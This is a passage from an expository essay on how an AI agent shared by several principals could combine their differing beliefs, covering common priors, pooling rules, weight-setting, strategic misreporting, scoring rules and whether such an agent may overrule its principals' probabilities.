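A common prior can also exist for the uninteresting reason that it gives zero probability to the case where people disagree. Suppose Alice and Bob will both learn whether a cake is plain or coloured. If it is coloured, she will be 90% sure it is red and he will be 90% sure it is green. A prior that is certain the cake is plain fits both of them. No bet can make both expect a gain if the cake is plain, so Samet's condition for a common prior holds. But Alice and Bob would still both want to sign a contract that pays nothing if the cake is plain and settles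 their bet on the colour if it isn't.

Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, call such a contract an acceptable bet: nobody ever expects to lose, and somebody sometimes expects to gain. They credit Morris with the theorem that, with finitely many states, no acceptable bet exists if and only if some common prior gives positive probability to everything anyone might learn. This stricter kind of common prior is the relevant one for a shared agent, because the cake may well turn out to be coloured.

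Hellman and Pintér extend the theorem to infinitely many states. In this setting, they construct two examples in which two people share the same possible priors, yet only one of the examples allows an acceptable bet. So no distribution or set of distributions that the two people share can determine whether such a bet exists. Hellman and Pintér prefer to speak of consistent beliefs instead of a common prior.

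### The dispute over the assumption

Aumann was unsure about Harsanyi's doctrine. People who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities, which Aumann thought might count as evidence against a common prior. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning, such as ignoring unpleasant information.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists treat utilities as personal but not probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each decision-maker. Ziv Hellman reports one common justification, that models with different priors can generate virtually any outcome. That may be a good reason for an economist who wants testable predictions to assume a common prior, but it doesn't help someone designing an agent whose principals disagree.

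Another objection is that the assumption may be meaningless. The economist Faruk Gul argued this in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), a response to Aumann's claim that equilibrium in games follows from the Bayesian view of the world. On one reading, a model of people's information describes only what they believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. They then never held a prior at an earlier stage, so an assumption about that stage cannot be interpreted. On the other reading, the earlier stage was real, but Gul considers this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian". In a reply the same year, Aumann maintained that differences in probabilities reflect differences in information.

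The link with betting partly answers Gul's objection. Whether Alice and Bob would both welcome some bet depends on their present beliefs, so the assumption has a meaning even if they never had a prior stage. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) responds to the same worry by characterizing two local versions of the assumption, which concern the beliefs people hold in the actual state.

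However, it may be very hard to tell whether real people have a common prior. *Approximately Common Priors* (Lipman, 1995) shows that the assumption makes essentially no difference if people's priors rule out the same states and we look only at finitely many levels of belief, such as what Alice believes, what she believes Bob believes, and so on up to some limit. This is because some other model with a common prior fits those levels just as well. An agent could therefore ask Alice and Bob about their beliefs, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs, without ever finding out whether they disagree because of their evidence or their priors, so it has to ask about the evidence too.

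The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that when disagreement is reasonable depends crucially on the assumption that everyone starts from the same prior. Hanson's paper *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* argues that people who attribute their disagreement to different priors must also disagree about where those priors came from.

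Suppose genes gave Alice a 90% prior that the cake is red and gave Bob a 10% prior, and Alice thinks the genes could just as easily have been swapped, whatever the cake's colour. Then her gene is no evidence about the cake, so whichever gene she got, her probability for red should be the same as it was before she considered her genes. But she would be at 90% with one gene and 10% with the other. To defend her 90%, she must believe that she was more likely to get the gene that favours red if the cake is red than if it isn't. Bob must believe something similar about his own prior and deny it about hers.

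For genes and cakes this belief is absurd, and Alice should probably move towards Bob. It is more reasonable for a doctor, because her training makes her hunches about illness more accurate. But the argument requires people to assign probabilities to the ways they could have got their priors. A strict subjective Bayesian could refuse to do this, arguing that reasoning starts from a prior.

Critch rejects the idea that people actually start from the same prior. In an interview with the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Critch argued that a person's prior dates from before they had met many other people, and that people differ in genes, culture and education. Filan suggested thinking of a prior as the way a person forms beliefs today, which they could revise through argument as well as evidence. Critch replied that someone who revises their prior in this way is changing which Bayesian they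 are rather than acting as a Bayesian.

Critch also doubts that people often have common knowledge of their disagreement. Two people might argue about privacy from AI systems until they reach a factual question, such as whether people without a certain kind of privacy will be distressed. They may go home thinking they have found exactly where they disagree, even though one counts feeling a bit sweaty as distress and the other doesn't. In Critch's experience, when people with a persistent disagreement keep talking, they can always find some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information.

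If that is right, it weakens the case for the own-beliefs agent as well as for Aumann's theorem, because Critch's theorem also assumes that the principals' beliefs are common knowledge. Alice and Bob could approve a bet on that assumption and later discover that they had meant different things by "red".

### Combining evidence instead of opinions

If Alice and Bob do have a common prior, averaging their opinions is a mistake, even when the average looks fair. The agent should instead work out what someone with that prior would believe after seeing all of Alice's and Bob's evidence.

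If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the state, the agent can use multiplicative pooling. It has to divide the product by the common prior p₀, which would otherwise count twice:

p(s) is proportional to p₁(s) × p₂(s) / p₀(s).

With n people, it divides by the prior n − 1 times.

Suppose everyone knows that 80% of the bakery's cakes are red and the rest are green. After separate observations, Alice is 90% sure that a particular cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Alice's evidence has raised the odds of red from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25, while Bob's has lowered them from 4:1 to 1:9, a factor of 36. Bob's evidence is much stronger, although the two are equally confident, because he started from a prior that favoured red. The combined odds are 9 × (1/9) / 4, or 1 to 4, so the agent should give red a probability of 20%, rather than the 50% it would get by averaging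 their probabilities.

Aumann's coin example helps show that the choice of states also matters. Alice and Bob don't know how biased a coin is, and both start by treating every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each sees one toss in private. A person who sees a head then gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and a person who sees a tail gives it 1/3. If one sees a head and the other a tail, they can infer this from each other's probabilities, and both move to 1/2.

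Suppose that both see heads. They both report 2/3, so any average of their reports is also 2/3. If the agent applies the formula to the next toss, it starts from even odds and doubles them twice, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%. But the right probability after two heads in two tosses is 3/4. The tosses are independent once we know the coin's bias, but not if we know only how the next toss will land. The agent gets 3/4 if it applies the formula to the bias and then works out the chance of heads.

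Aumann points out that a report of 2/3 could also come from three heads in four tosses. If Alice saw one head and Bob saw three heads and a tail, together they saw four heads in five tosses, and the right answer is 5/7, or about 71%. The same pair of reports can therefore support different conclusions, depending on how much evidence is behind each. An agent should collect the evidence whenever it can, which also avoids counting an observation twice if both people saw it.

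### Complementary ignorance

Private evidence can mislead an agent even when its principals agree. Suppose Alice and Bob both start out believing that a cake has a 40% chance of being red, a 20% chance of being green and a 40% chance of being white. Alice learns that it isn't white, and Bob learns that it isn't red. Each then gives green a probability of one third, and so does a linear pool of their beliefs. But their combined evidence shows that the cake is green.

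Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, credit Mongin and Pivato with identifying this problem, known as complementary ignorance. In their example, two people and a planner each observe something different, and all three assign an event a probability of 75%. Any two of them could have ruled the event out by sharing what they observed. A Pareto principle that applies only when people agree on the probabilities would still require the planner to act on the 75%.

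A logarithmic pool gets the green cake case right, because Alice assigns zero probability to white and Bob assigns zero to red, which leaves only green. Pivato and Tchouante note that a planner can recover this kind of private information from what each person has ruled out. But weaker evidence rules out no color. Suppose Alice's glimpse of the cake is four times as likely if the cake is red or green as if it is white, and Bob's is four times as likely if it is green or white as if it is red.

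| | Red | Green | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Alice | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Bob | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Linear pool | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Combined evidence | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Alice and Bob agree that green has a 29% chance, so both would turn down a ticket worth 10 on green in favour of a certain 4. The agent would also turn it down with either pool. With the combined evidence, the ticket's expected value is 5, and Alice and Bob would both want it if they talked.

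Pivato and Tchouante respond by applying the Pareto principle only where private information can't affect the odds. People with very different beliefs about a measured quantity may still agree that a digit far along in its decimal expansion is about equally likely to be odd or even. Respecting unanimous preferences about gambles like that is enough to make the group's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, without restricting the group's beliefs. They argue that choosing the group's beliefs is an epistemic problem while combining utilities is an ethical one, so there is no reason for one theorem to solve both. This separation is useful for a shared agent, which can keep Harsanyi's sum and still combine evidence in whatever way suits the evidence.

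### When the priors really differ

Aumann thought that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information implicitly, but not if the differences between their priors are "innate". If Alice and Bob have shared all their evidence and are still at 90% and 10%, an agent that acts on 50% is compromising between them without having learned anything about the cake. Any good reasons to accept the compromise have to come from fairness or from the benefits of a single consistent prior.

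Most disagreements probably involve both evidence and priors, and the agent should handle the two separately. Suppose Alice's prior for red was 80% and Bob's was 20%. Alice then sees something that triples the odds of red, and Bob independently sees something that halves them. They report 92% and 11%, which average to about 52%. An agent that knows their priors and the strength of their evidence can instead pool the priors, which gives 50% with equal weights under either pool, and then multiply the odds by 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 to get 60%.

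If Alice and Bob share their evidence, they move to 86% and 27%. Provided they agree on what the evidence means, it justifies multiplying the odds by 1.5 whichever of them had the better prior, but it doesn't justify starting from 50%.

Agents that different groups build separately may also need to agree on a prior. The researcher Jesse Clifton has suggested this to avoid conflicts over threats. Suppose one agent demands something from another and may or may not be committed to carrying out a threat if the target refuses. The target would lose 4 units of utility by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out, so it gives in only if it thinks the first agent is more than 40% likely to be committed. The first agent assumes that the target puts this probability at 60%, expects it to give in, and commits. The target actually puts it at 20% and refuses, so the first agent carries out the threat,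 which is the worst outcome for both. With an agreed prior, the first agent would have known that the target would refuse and would have had no reason to commit.

Clifton proposes that developers could agree in advance on how their agents will form such probabilities from public data, at least for the highest-stakes encounters. Principals who share one pooled agent don't have this problem among themselves, but their agent could still have it with someone else's agent.

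## Setting the weights and getting honest reports

Most of the theorems that lead to a linear or logarithmic pool don't specify the belief weights, so someone has to choose them, and that choice can determine the decision. With a linear pool, for example, Alice gets her treatment only if she has more than 62.5% of the belief weight.

Equal weights give each principal the same influence over the pooled beliefs, regardless of how much they know. This is easy to defend to people who share an agent, but it makes each person's influence depend on who else counts as a principal. Each person who joins the household and agrees with Bob reduces Alice's say over her own treatment.

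Weights could also depend on people's stakes. Feys (2026), in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, studies a similar choice for programs that use investors' deposits to trade crypto-assets by a formula. To combine the investors' preferred formulas, Feys arrives at a rule with the same form as the logarithmic pool. If weights are proportional to deposits, an investor who withdraws some money also changes the formula for everyone else. Feys proves that, among these rules, only equal weights avoid this. A company that weighted its funders' beliefs by their contributions would have the same problem, because the agent's factual beliefs would change whenever a funder reduced their contribution.

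Weighting by expertise is probably more likely to produce accurate beliefs. But it gives the doctor more say than the patient, even over decisions that affect only the patient, and whoever sets the weights has to judge who knows more. Measuring people's track records can replace that judgement, but only for questions whose answers eventually become known.

### Which rule predicts better

To find out how much the choice of pooling rule matters, Tammet and colleagues simulated several ways two reports about a yes-or-no question could arise, with 100,000 rounds for each. They compared every rule with a forecaster who knows the correct probability given the two reports. The table shows each rule's extra log loss per forecast, in bits.

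| How the reports arise | Average | Logarithmic pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each applies to one of two equally likely readings of the question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Each rests on separate evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Each rests on separate evidence but doubles the log-odds it justifies | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

The zeros were expected, because the researchers had already derived which rule is correct in each case. The sizes of the other losses are more informative. After ten rounds of Kelly betting, a loss of 0.089 bits leaves a gambler with 54% of the wealth of one who knows the correct probability. The logarithmic pool is never far off in these three cases, so it looks like a reasonable choice for a designer who doesn't know where the principals' opinions come from.

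People's evidence usually overlaps in part, and no simple rule handles that well. Tammet and colleagues also simulated two sources that share one observation and have one private observation each. They raised both probabilities to the same exponent, multiplied them, and tried a range of exponents. An exponent of 0.5 gives the logarithmic pool, and 1 gives multiplicative pooling. The best exponent was 0.6, but it still lost 0.044 bits per forecast because the right correction depends on what each source saw in that round. Two 2014 studies of forecasting tournaments found that forecasts improved when the average log-odds were moved further from even odds, which is consistent with each forecaster knowing something the others didn't.

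Wrong weights also reduce accuracy. When the two readings of a question have probabilities of 70% and 30%, an equal-weight average loses 0.022 bits per forecast. All these simulations involve only two reports, and the researchers knew how the reports arose, which a designer usually doesn't know.

### Scores and track records

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if forecasters expect the highest score from reporting what they believe. The quadratic and logarithmic scores are both proper, and Neyman and Roughgarden show that each has a matching method of pooling forecasts.

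For a yes-or-no question, a forecast's score difference is its score if the answer is yes minus its score if the answer is no. The matching pool is the forecast whose score difference equals the weighted average of the principals' score differences. Under the quadratic score, a forecast of p has a difference of 4p − 2, so averaging the differences means averaging the probabilities, and the matching pool is the linear pool. Under the logarithmic score, the difference is ln p − ln(1 − p), the log-odds, so the matching pool is the logarithmic pool.

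Neyman and Roughgarden justify this pairing by imagining an agent who subcontracts a forecast. Suppose a client pays the agent a logarithmic score, and the agent pays Alice and Bob half a logarithmic score each. Alice reports 99% and Bob 50%. If the agent forecasts their logarithmic pool of 91%, it keeps 0.26 whatever the answer. If it forecasts the linear pool of 74.5%, it keeps 1.28 if the answer is no but only 0.06 if it is yes. The pool that matches the scoring rule always maximizes the agent's guaranteed profit. The quadratic score treats probabilities of 1% and 0.1% as almost the same, so a designer who thinks the difference matters a great deal should prefer the logarithmic score and its pool.

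The pairing also makes the weights easier to learn. The score of the matching pool is a concave function of the weights, so any local peak is also a global one. After each outcome, the agent can move the weights a little in the direction that would have improved its last score. Its regret is the difference between its total score and that of the best fixed weights in hindsight. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that, for bounded scores such as the quadratic, regret grows no faster than √T over T forecasts, so regret per forecast shrinks towards zero.

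The logarithmic score has no such bound, so one bad forecast can give a logarithmic pool a very large loss. Suppose Alice has half the weight and gives a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ to something that then happens, while Bob gives it 50%. The agent's log loss is about 50, compared with 0.7 for Bob. If Bob then forecasts the next 99 outcomes perfectly, the agent can't reduce the gap in those rounds. Because of cases like this, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, assume that the forecasters are calibrated, so that, for example, events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Their algorithm's expected regret then grows no faster than √T log T.

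Alice and Bob can't both be calibrated if she always gives red 90% and he always gives it 10%. But the same bound holds if nobody understates a probability by more than some fixed factor. Someone who never goes below 10% can't understate a probability by more than a factor of ten, so the bound covers ordinary disagreement and fails only for people who are wrongly almost certain.

Unlike Bayesian updating, learning the weights can settle on a mixture of the principals' beliefs. If Alice gives the coin a 10% chance of heads, Bob gives it 50%, and the true chance is 30%, the best fixed weights for a linear pool are equal. But an agent that keeps adjusting its weights this way could accept bets that add up to a sure loss, so designers should learn the weights from past questions before they build the prior.

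None of this changes the utility weights. If Alice's record raises her belief weight to 75%, a linear pool puts the chance that her treatment works at 70%, and the agent provides it. If Bob's record raises his to 75%, the chance is 30% and the agent refuses. In both cases the agent cuts the cake in half. Accuracy does give a principal some power, though. If Bob has the better record, his opinion counts for more than Alice's in a decision about her own health.

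### Why principals exaggerate

So far the principals have reported their beliefs honestly, but a principal who expects the agent to average the reports has a reason to misreport. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) shows this for people who want exactly the same thing. Suppose the agent divides Alice and Bob's joint savings between two assets that cost the same, one that pays only if the cake is red and one that pays only if it is green. Both people have logarithmic utility in the total, so the best share to put on red equals the probability of red. Alice thinks this probability is 80%, and Bob thinks it is 60%.

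If both are honest, the agent puts 70% on red. Alice would like 80%, which she can get by reporting 100%. Bob would like 60%, which he can then get by reporting 20%. Alice can't report more than 100%, so neither changes their report again. The agent acts on Bob's 60%, and their reports are 80 points apart, which overstates the 20-point difference in their beliefs.

In general, the pooled belief for two people is the median of their two true beliefs and 50%. When Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green, they report 100% and 0% for red, and the pool stays at 50%, as it would have with honest reports.

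With three colours, exaggeration can leave both people worse off. Suppose Alice gives red and green 50% each, and Bob gives green and white 50% each. The average of their honest reports gives green 50% and red and white 25% each. But each gains by overstating the colour only they believe in, until Alice reports two thirds for red, Bob reports two thirds for white, and both report one third for green. The average then gives every colour a third. Chambers and colleagues point out that both would have preferred the honest average.

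A linear pool at least limits the damage from dishonest reports, because a principal can't move it by more than their own belief weight. Even if Alice claims to be certain that her treatment will work, equal weights give a probability of only 55%. The agent requires 60%, so it still refuses. With a logarithmic pool, she can raise the probability to 62% by reporting 96%, and she gets the treatment.

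Feys shows that anyone with a weight strictly between zero and one can make a logarithmic pool match their own belief exactly, if the other reports stay fixed. To get 90% here, Alice must report odds of 729 to 1, or about 99.9%. If Bob responds in the same way, their reports never settle, because each has to keep giving a more extreme report to offset the other's.

### Rules that resist exaggeration

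Feys uses this manipulation to prove an impossibility theorem. It applies when there are at least three outcomes and at least two principals, all of whom give every outcome a positive probability. No pool can meet all of these conditions:

- It is externally Bayesian.
- It preserves unanimous beliefs.
- It treats the principals alike.
- It varies continuously with their reports, and isn't constant.
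- Nobody can ever bring it closer to their true belief by misreporting.

Closeness here means Aitchison distance, which compares two distributions' log-odds for each pair of outcomes. The squared differences in log-odds are added up and divided by the number of outcomes, and the distance is the square root of the result. If the pool need not treat principals alike, the only pool that meets the other conditions copies a single principal's beliefs.

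The proof uses Genest's theorem to show that the pool must be logarithmic, so it also needs Genest's condition that the pool handle each outcome separately before rescaling. The theorem fails without it. With three colours and three principals, an agent could take the median of the principals' log-odds of red against green, and separately the median of ln(red × green / white²), and work out the probabilities from these two numbers. Shared evidence that excludes no colour shifts everyone's figures equally, so the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter. Nobody can pull either median towards their own figure by misreporting. The squared Aitchison distance is a weighted sum of the squared differences in the two figures, so misreporting can't bring the pool closer to a principal's beliefs by that measure.

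However, this rule's odds of red against white depend on what people think about green. If everyone learns that the cake isn't green, their updated beliefs no longer contain the information that the rule uses. The rule therefore violates Dietrich's stricter version of external Bayesianity, which covers evidence that excludes states. A designer who wants to satisfy that version, along with Dietrich's other conditions, must use the logarithmic pool, which people can manipulate.

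For a yes-or-no question, the agent can encourage honest reports by using a median. In the savings example, it could announce that it will use the median of Alice's report, Bob's report and 50%. Alice and Bob would then have no reason to lie, and the agent would reach the same 60% as before. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe a case from 1907 in which Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses of the weight of an ox. The median was within 1% of the true weight, and no one could have moved it closer to their own estimate by changing their guess.

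Medians can be inconsistent when questions are linked. Probabilities for three colours are linked because they must sum to one, and Alice, Bob and Carol's medians did not. Dietrich and List prove that with three or more linked questions, someone can sometimes move an answer towards their own by misreporting, if the rule accepts any consistent reports, gives consistent answers, treats people alike, and does not favour either answer when the group splits into two camps.

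Dietrich and List add that people may not use such an opportunity to manipulate, depending on how much they know about the others' judgements and whether they care about being truthful. This offers little reassurance for a shared agent, because Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs, which is the information a manipulator needs.

The agent may also have to ask people what they want. Chambers and colleagues describe a 2020 theorem by Bahel and Sprumont about rules that choose based on reported beliefs and tastes. If such a rule respects unanimity and nobody can gain by lying, then in each state of the world a single person must dictate the outcome, so the rule could never cut a cake in half for two selfish people.

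### Paying for honest reports

Under a proper scoring rule, Alice expects the highest score if she reports what she believes, but she also cares what the agent does. With a logarithmic pool, reporting 96% instead of 90% gets her a treatment she values at 3 units of utility. Under the quadratic score, the lie lowers her expected score by 2 × 0.06² = 0.0072, so each point of score would have to be worth more than 400 units of utility to her to keep her honest. Under the logarithmic score, the lie lowers her expected score by about 0.034, and a point would still have to be worth about 90 units.

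However, small exaggerations barely lower a principal's expected score, because expected scores are nearly flat around the honest report. In the savings example, Alice benefits from even a slight move of the pool towards her belief, so she will exaggerate at least a little however large the payments are. Learned weights have a similar weakness, because a principal can build up a good record on questions they don't care about and then exaggerate on one they do.

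In some cases there is also nothing to score. If the agent refuses the treatment, nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

Payments can also encourage collusion, a problem that Neyman and Roughgarden trace to earlier work by Chun and Shachter. If Alice believes 99% and Bob believes 50%, and each is paid by a logarithmic score, they can both report their pooled belief of 91% and together earn 0.51 more whatever happens. The agent's logarithmic pool is still 91%, so its decisions don't change, but it pays more and can no longer tell from their reports which of them knew more.

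### Priors from a language model

The agent first has to turn what people say into probabilities. *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) proposes using a language model for this step. Each participant describes their beliefs in words, the model converts the description into the parameters of a probability distribution, and a central server combines the distributions with a logarithmic pool.

Huang tested the idea with Google's Gemini 2.5 on the bias of a coin. The model converted each belief into a beta distribution, whose two parameters act roughly like counts of heads and tails. A weak suspicion that the coin favours heads became (1.60, 1.40), and a vague memory that it favours tails became (1.50, 2.00). An equal-weight logarithmic pool of beta distributions averages the parameters, which gives (1.55, 1.70) and a mean chance of heads of 47.7%. The variance of the pooled prior lies between those of the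 two originals, although Huang describes it as slightly more uncertain than either.

A participant can gain influence in this system just by sounding more certain. In a separate test, the model turned "quite confident" that the coin is fair into (5, 5), and "very certain" that it favours heads into (18, 2). The means are 50% and 90%, but an equal-weight logarithmic pool would have a mean of 77%, closer to the second report because its total count is larger. Huang says that the weights should reflect expertise or reliability, but the experiment uses equal weights and doesn't test what happens when people exaggerate.

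The method also takes a lot of computation when beliefs are more complicated. The model described the waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser as a combination of two bell curves, centred on 55 and 80 minutes. Huang calculates that an exact pool of ten such priors would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 components, so the server has to approximate the pool. Huang also found that repeating the same prompt gives slightly different numbers. LLM-Prior produces priors for statistical models and doesn't deal with utilities, so an agent that serves several people would still need another way to find out what they want.

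## Whether the agent may overrule its principals' beliefs

Even if Alice and Bob report their beliefs honestly and a designer chooses sensible weights, the pooled agent will act as if the chance of red is 50%, which neither of them believes, and will refuse a policy they both want. It needs some justification for overruling the people it serves.

### The case for overruling

The usual justification is that people can be wrong about facts but not about what they like. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler compare two trades. In one, Mary and John each have a banana and a mango. A banana is worth two mangoes to Mary, and a mango is worth two bananas to John, so Mary swaps her mango for John's banana and both are better off. In the other, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3.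 They bet their dollars on it, and each expects to end up with $1.33.

The same equations describe both trades, with "a dollar if oil is expensive" in place of a banana and "a dollar if oil is cheap" in place of a mango. But Mary and John can both be right about which fruit they prefer, whereas the chance of expensive oil can't be both 2/3 and 1/3. Ann gains on average only if that chance is above a half, and Bill only if it is below. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, since no shared reasoning could lead both of them to the deal.

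Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, add the example of a woman who sells a ring for $100. If the buyer finds the ring beautiful, nobody would object to the sale. If he buys it because he thinks it will let him foresee the future, the sale feels like a hoax, even though he is just as willing. Gayer and colleagues point out that people argue about beliefs and revise them when they see evidence, but don't try to prove that someone else should prefer carrots to broccoli. They also note that utilities still matter after the uncertainty is resolved, but the old probabilities don't. For a shared agent, this second point seems the better reason to treat beliefs differently from utilities. Once the cake turns out to be green, Alice's confidence in red is no use to anyone, but she still wants cake, and the own-beliefs agent gives her none.

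The argument shows that Alice or Bob is wrong, but not that 50% is right. If either of them has the correct probability, the pooled figure is wrong. So the agent has grounds to discount their agreement on the bet, but it needs a further reason to refuse it.

The argument also applies only to beliefs that conflict. In the case where Alice and Bob both gave white a 10% chance but disagreed about red and green, the logarithmic pool gave white 35%. An agent using that pool would pay 2 for a ticket worth 10 if the cake is white, expecting to gain 1.5, although Alice and Bob would both expect to lose 1. That incompatible beliefs can't all be right doesn't justify this purchase, because Alice and Bob agree about white.

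### The case for leaving beliefs alone

The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl have proposed that a government agency approve new financial products only if people are likely to use them more for insurance than for gambling. In reply, Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, sees no good reason to stop two investors from trading if they know they are doing so only because they disagree, and nobody else gets hurt. A rule against such trades could also stop an investor who thinks a market is in a bubble from betting against the majority. Duffie is more open to restrictions for people whose gambling has a demonstrable neurological cause, but this doesn't apply to Alice and Bob.

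Duffie also argues that people's choices, like those of the own-beliefs agent, don't reveal how much comes from beliefs and how much from tastes. Someone who gives red a 90% chance makes the same choices as someone who gives it 50% but cares 1.8 times as much about what happens if the cake is red and 0.2 times as much about what happens if it is green, because 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If Alice had those tastes and Bob had the opposite ones, giving her the red cakes and him the green ones would be an ordinary trade, like Mary and John's. Duffie asks why a regulator should permit trade based on different tastes but forbid trade based on different beliefs.

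One answer is that the difference shows up afterwards, in how much Alice loses. If the cake is green and Bob gets all of it, an Alice who was mistaken has missed half a cake worth 20 to her, while an Alice who cares little for green cake has missed something worth 4. A shared agent can also ask its principals what they believe, although they may not answer honestly. Duffie notes that a speculator could always claim to be hedging a risk in her own preferences, and Alice could likewise tell the agent that she finds green cake unappetizing.

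*Betting under Common Beliefs* (Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub, 2026) shows that betting can be Pareto-optimal among people who agree on the odds, if one of them doesn't weight outcomes by their plain probabilities. A bet therefore doesn't prove that people disagree, and an agent that took every bet as a sign of factual error would in such cases be overruling somebody's attitude to risk.

Another difficulty is that nobody can choose the pool neutrally. The linear and logarithmic pools can give quite different answers, and so can different belief weights. Two people who disagree about a cake may also disagree about which of them knows more about cakes, so whoever sets the weights takes a side. This matters most when the decision depends on the pool, as it does for Alice's treatment but not for the duel.

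*Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs* (Crès and Tvede, 2018) argues that a consistent regulator has to allow every trade. It adds two risk-averse people, Cai and Djal, to the oil bet. Cai will have $2 if oil is expensive and 10 cents if it is cheap, while Djal will have the reverse. Cai shares Ann's beliefs and Djal shares Bill's. Ann can insure Cai by taking a dollar from him if oil is expensive and paying him a dollar if it is cheap. Bill can insure Djal with the opposite payments.

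Ann and Cai agree about the odds, and so do Bill and Djal, so the regulator should allow a trade between each pair. Crès and Tvede think it should still allow these trades if all four people submit them together. They also think that if the regulator allows a combination of two self-contained trades, it should allow either one alone. But the combination can also be split into a trade between Ann and Bill and a trade between Cai and Djal, because Ann's payments exactly offset Bill's and Cai's offset Djal's. The regulator therefore has to allow the trade between Ann and Bill, which is the original bet. Crès and Tvede extend this construction to every trade that all the parties want.

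The condition about splitting looks like the one to give up. When all four people trade, Ann and Bill take on risks that Cai and Djal need to shed, but when Ann and Bill trade alone, they create risks that neither of them had. In the example, Ann and Bill have utility linear in money, and the other two have logarithmic utility. With equal utility weights, the combined trade raises total utility by about 1.7 whatever happens to the price of oil, and the total for Ann and Bill doesn't change. A pooled agent therefore has a good reason to approve the combined trade but no reason to approve the bet between Ann and Bill alone.

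### Cooperation and fairness

Critch's case for respecting people's own beliefs is more practical. In the interview with Filan, Critch points out that people who negotiate over a shared agent can walk away, and will if the plan looks worse to them than their best alternative. The more improvements a plan leaves out that everyone would have welcomed, the more likely someone is to refuse it. Critch worries that refusals could lead companies to fight over technical standards, or even countries to fight wars over AI.

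Suppose Alice and Bob will fight over the cake if they can't agree on a robot. Each is 80% sure of winning, which is worth 30, and would lose 1 to bruises either way, so each values the fight at 0.8 × 30 − 1 = 23. The pooled agent would split the cake evenly, which is worth only 20 to each, so they reject it and fight, ending up with a total of 28. Each values the own-beliefs agent's policy at 27, so they accept it and end up with a total of 30. That is less than the 40 they would have had from sharing, but more than the 28 from fighting. The pooled agent's refusal to bet therefore leads Alice and Bob to make a more destructive bet by fighting.

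A designer who cares about total utility could instead offer just enough of a bet to get both people to agree. The robot flips a weighted coin before it starts. With a probability slightly above 3/7 it follows the winner-takes-all policy, and otherwise it cuts the cake in half. Each person then expects a little more than 23 and accepts, and the total averages about 35.7. But the designer has to know how good each person's alternative looks to them, and both have a reason to exaggerate it.

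Critch doesn't recommend the own-beliefs agent, though. Critch told Filan that the theorem describes how such an agent must behave, not how anyone should build one, and that it can lead to many bad outcomes. In Critch's example, a guest agrees to an interview on recording software they assume is safe, while the host knows it violates people's privacy. The guest takes part because of a false belief and is harmed later. An own-beliefs agent could repeat this at every step. Asked how the research might do harm, Critch imagined people adopting the formula because it looked excellent to each of them, and some of them losing badly because their expectations were wrong.

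Critch describes this as a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. The own-beliefs agent attracts people partly by letting them bet on their mistaken beliefs, then takes away their influence when they lose. Critch thinks Harsanyi's fixed weights give up some possible cooperation and would want to add a fairness constraint to them as well. He doesn't claim to know the right rule.

Filan replied that the stock market also rewards people who know more, yet it seems stable, and that someone who knows little can buy an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market. Critch answered that some people have revolted against the market, as in the Occupy Wall Street protests, and that it gives large amounts of resources to whoever predicts best.

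An own-beliefs agent could let a principal adopt the average of the others' beliefs, much as an index fund lets an investor hold the whole market. Suppose Carol, who knows nothing about cakes, joins Alice and Bob with an equal weight and chooses this option. Her forecast then always matches the agent's, so her priority stays at one third whatever the agent observes. This would protect people who know that they know little, but not the confident and mistaken people Critch has in mind.

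Critch suggests sharing information. An agent should leave people's preferences alone, but people can improve each other's beliefs. Critch would like institutions that jointly govern powerful AI systems to have ways of giving each other the same information. That would help only with disagreements that come from having different evidence.

### No-betting Pareto

Economists have also looked for tests of which unanimous preferences to respect. Under Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's no-betting Pareto dominance, one option dominates another only if everyone with a stake prefers it by their own beliefs and there is at least one probability distribution under which they would all gain. Nobody has to believe this distribution, but its existence shows that the deal could make sense to people who shared the same beliefs.

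| Change | Who gains, and at what probability | Shared belief under which both gain |
|---|---|---|
| Oil bet instead of no bet | Ann if expensive oil is more than 50% likely, Bill if it is less than 50% likely | None |
| Agnes and Barry's start-up deal | Agnes at any chance of success above zero, Barry above about 18% | Any chance above about 18% |
| Winner takes all instead of an even split | Alice if red is more than 2/3 likely, Bob if it is less than 1/3 likely | None |

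The start-up deal passes because Barry risks $1 million to gain $4.5 million, which is worthwhile at his own probability of 30% and even more so at Agnes's 90%. No shared belief works for the cake, because it would have to put the probability of red both above 2/3 and below 1/3.

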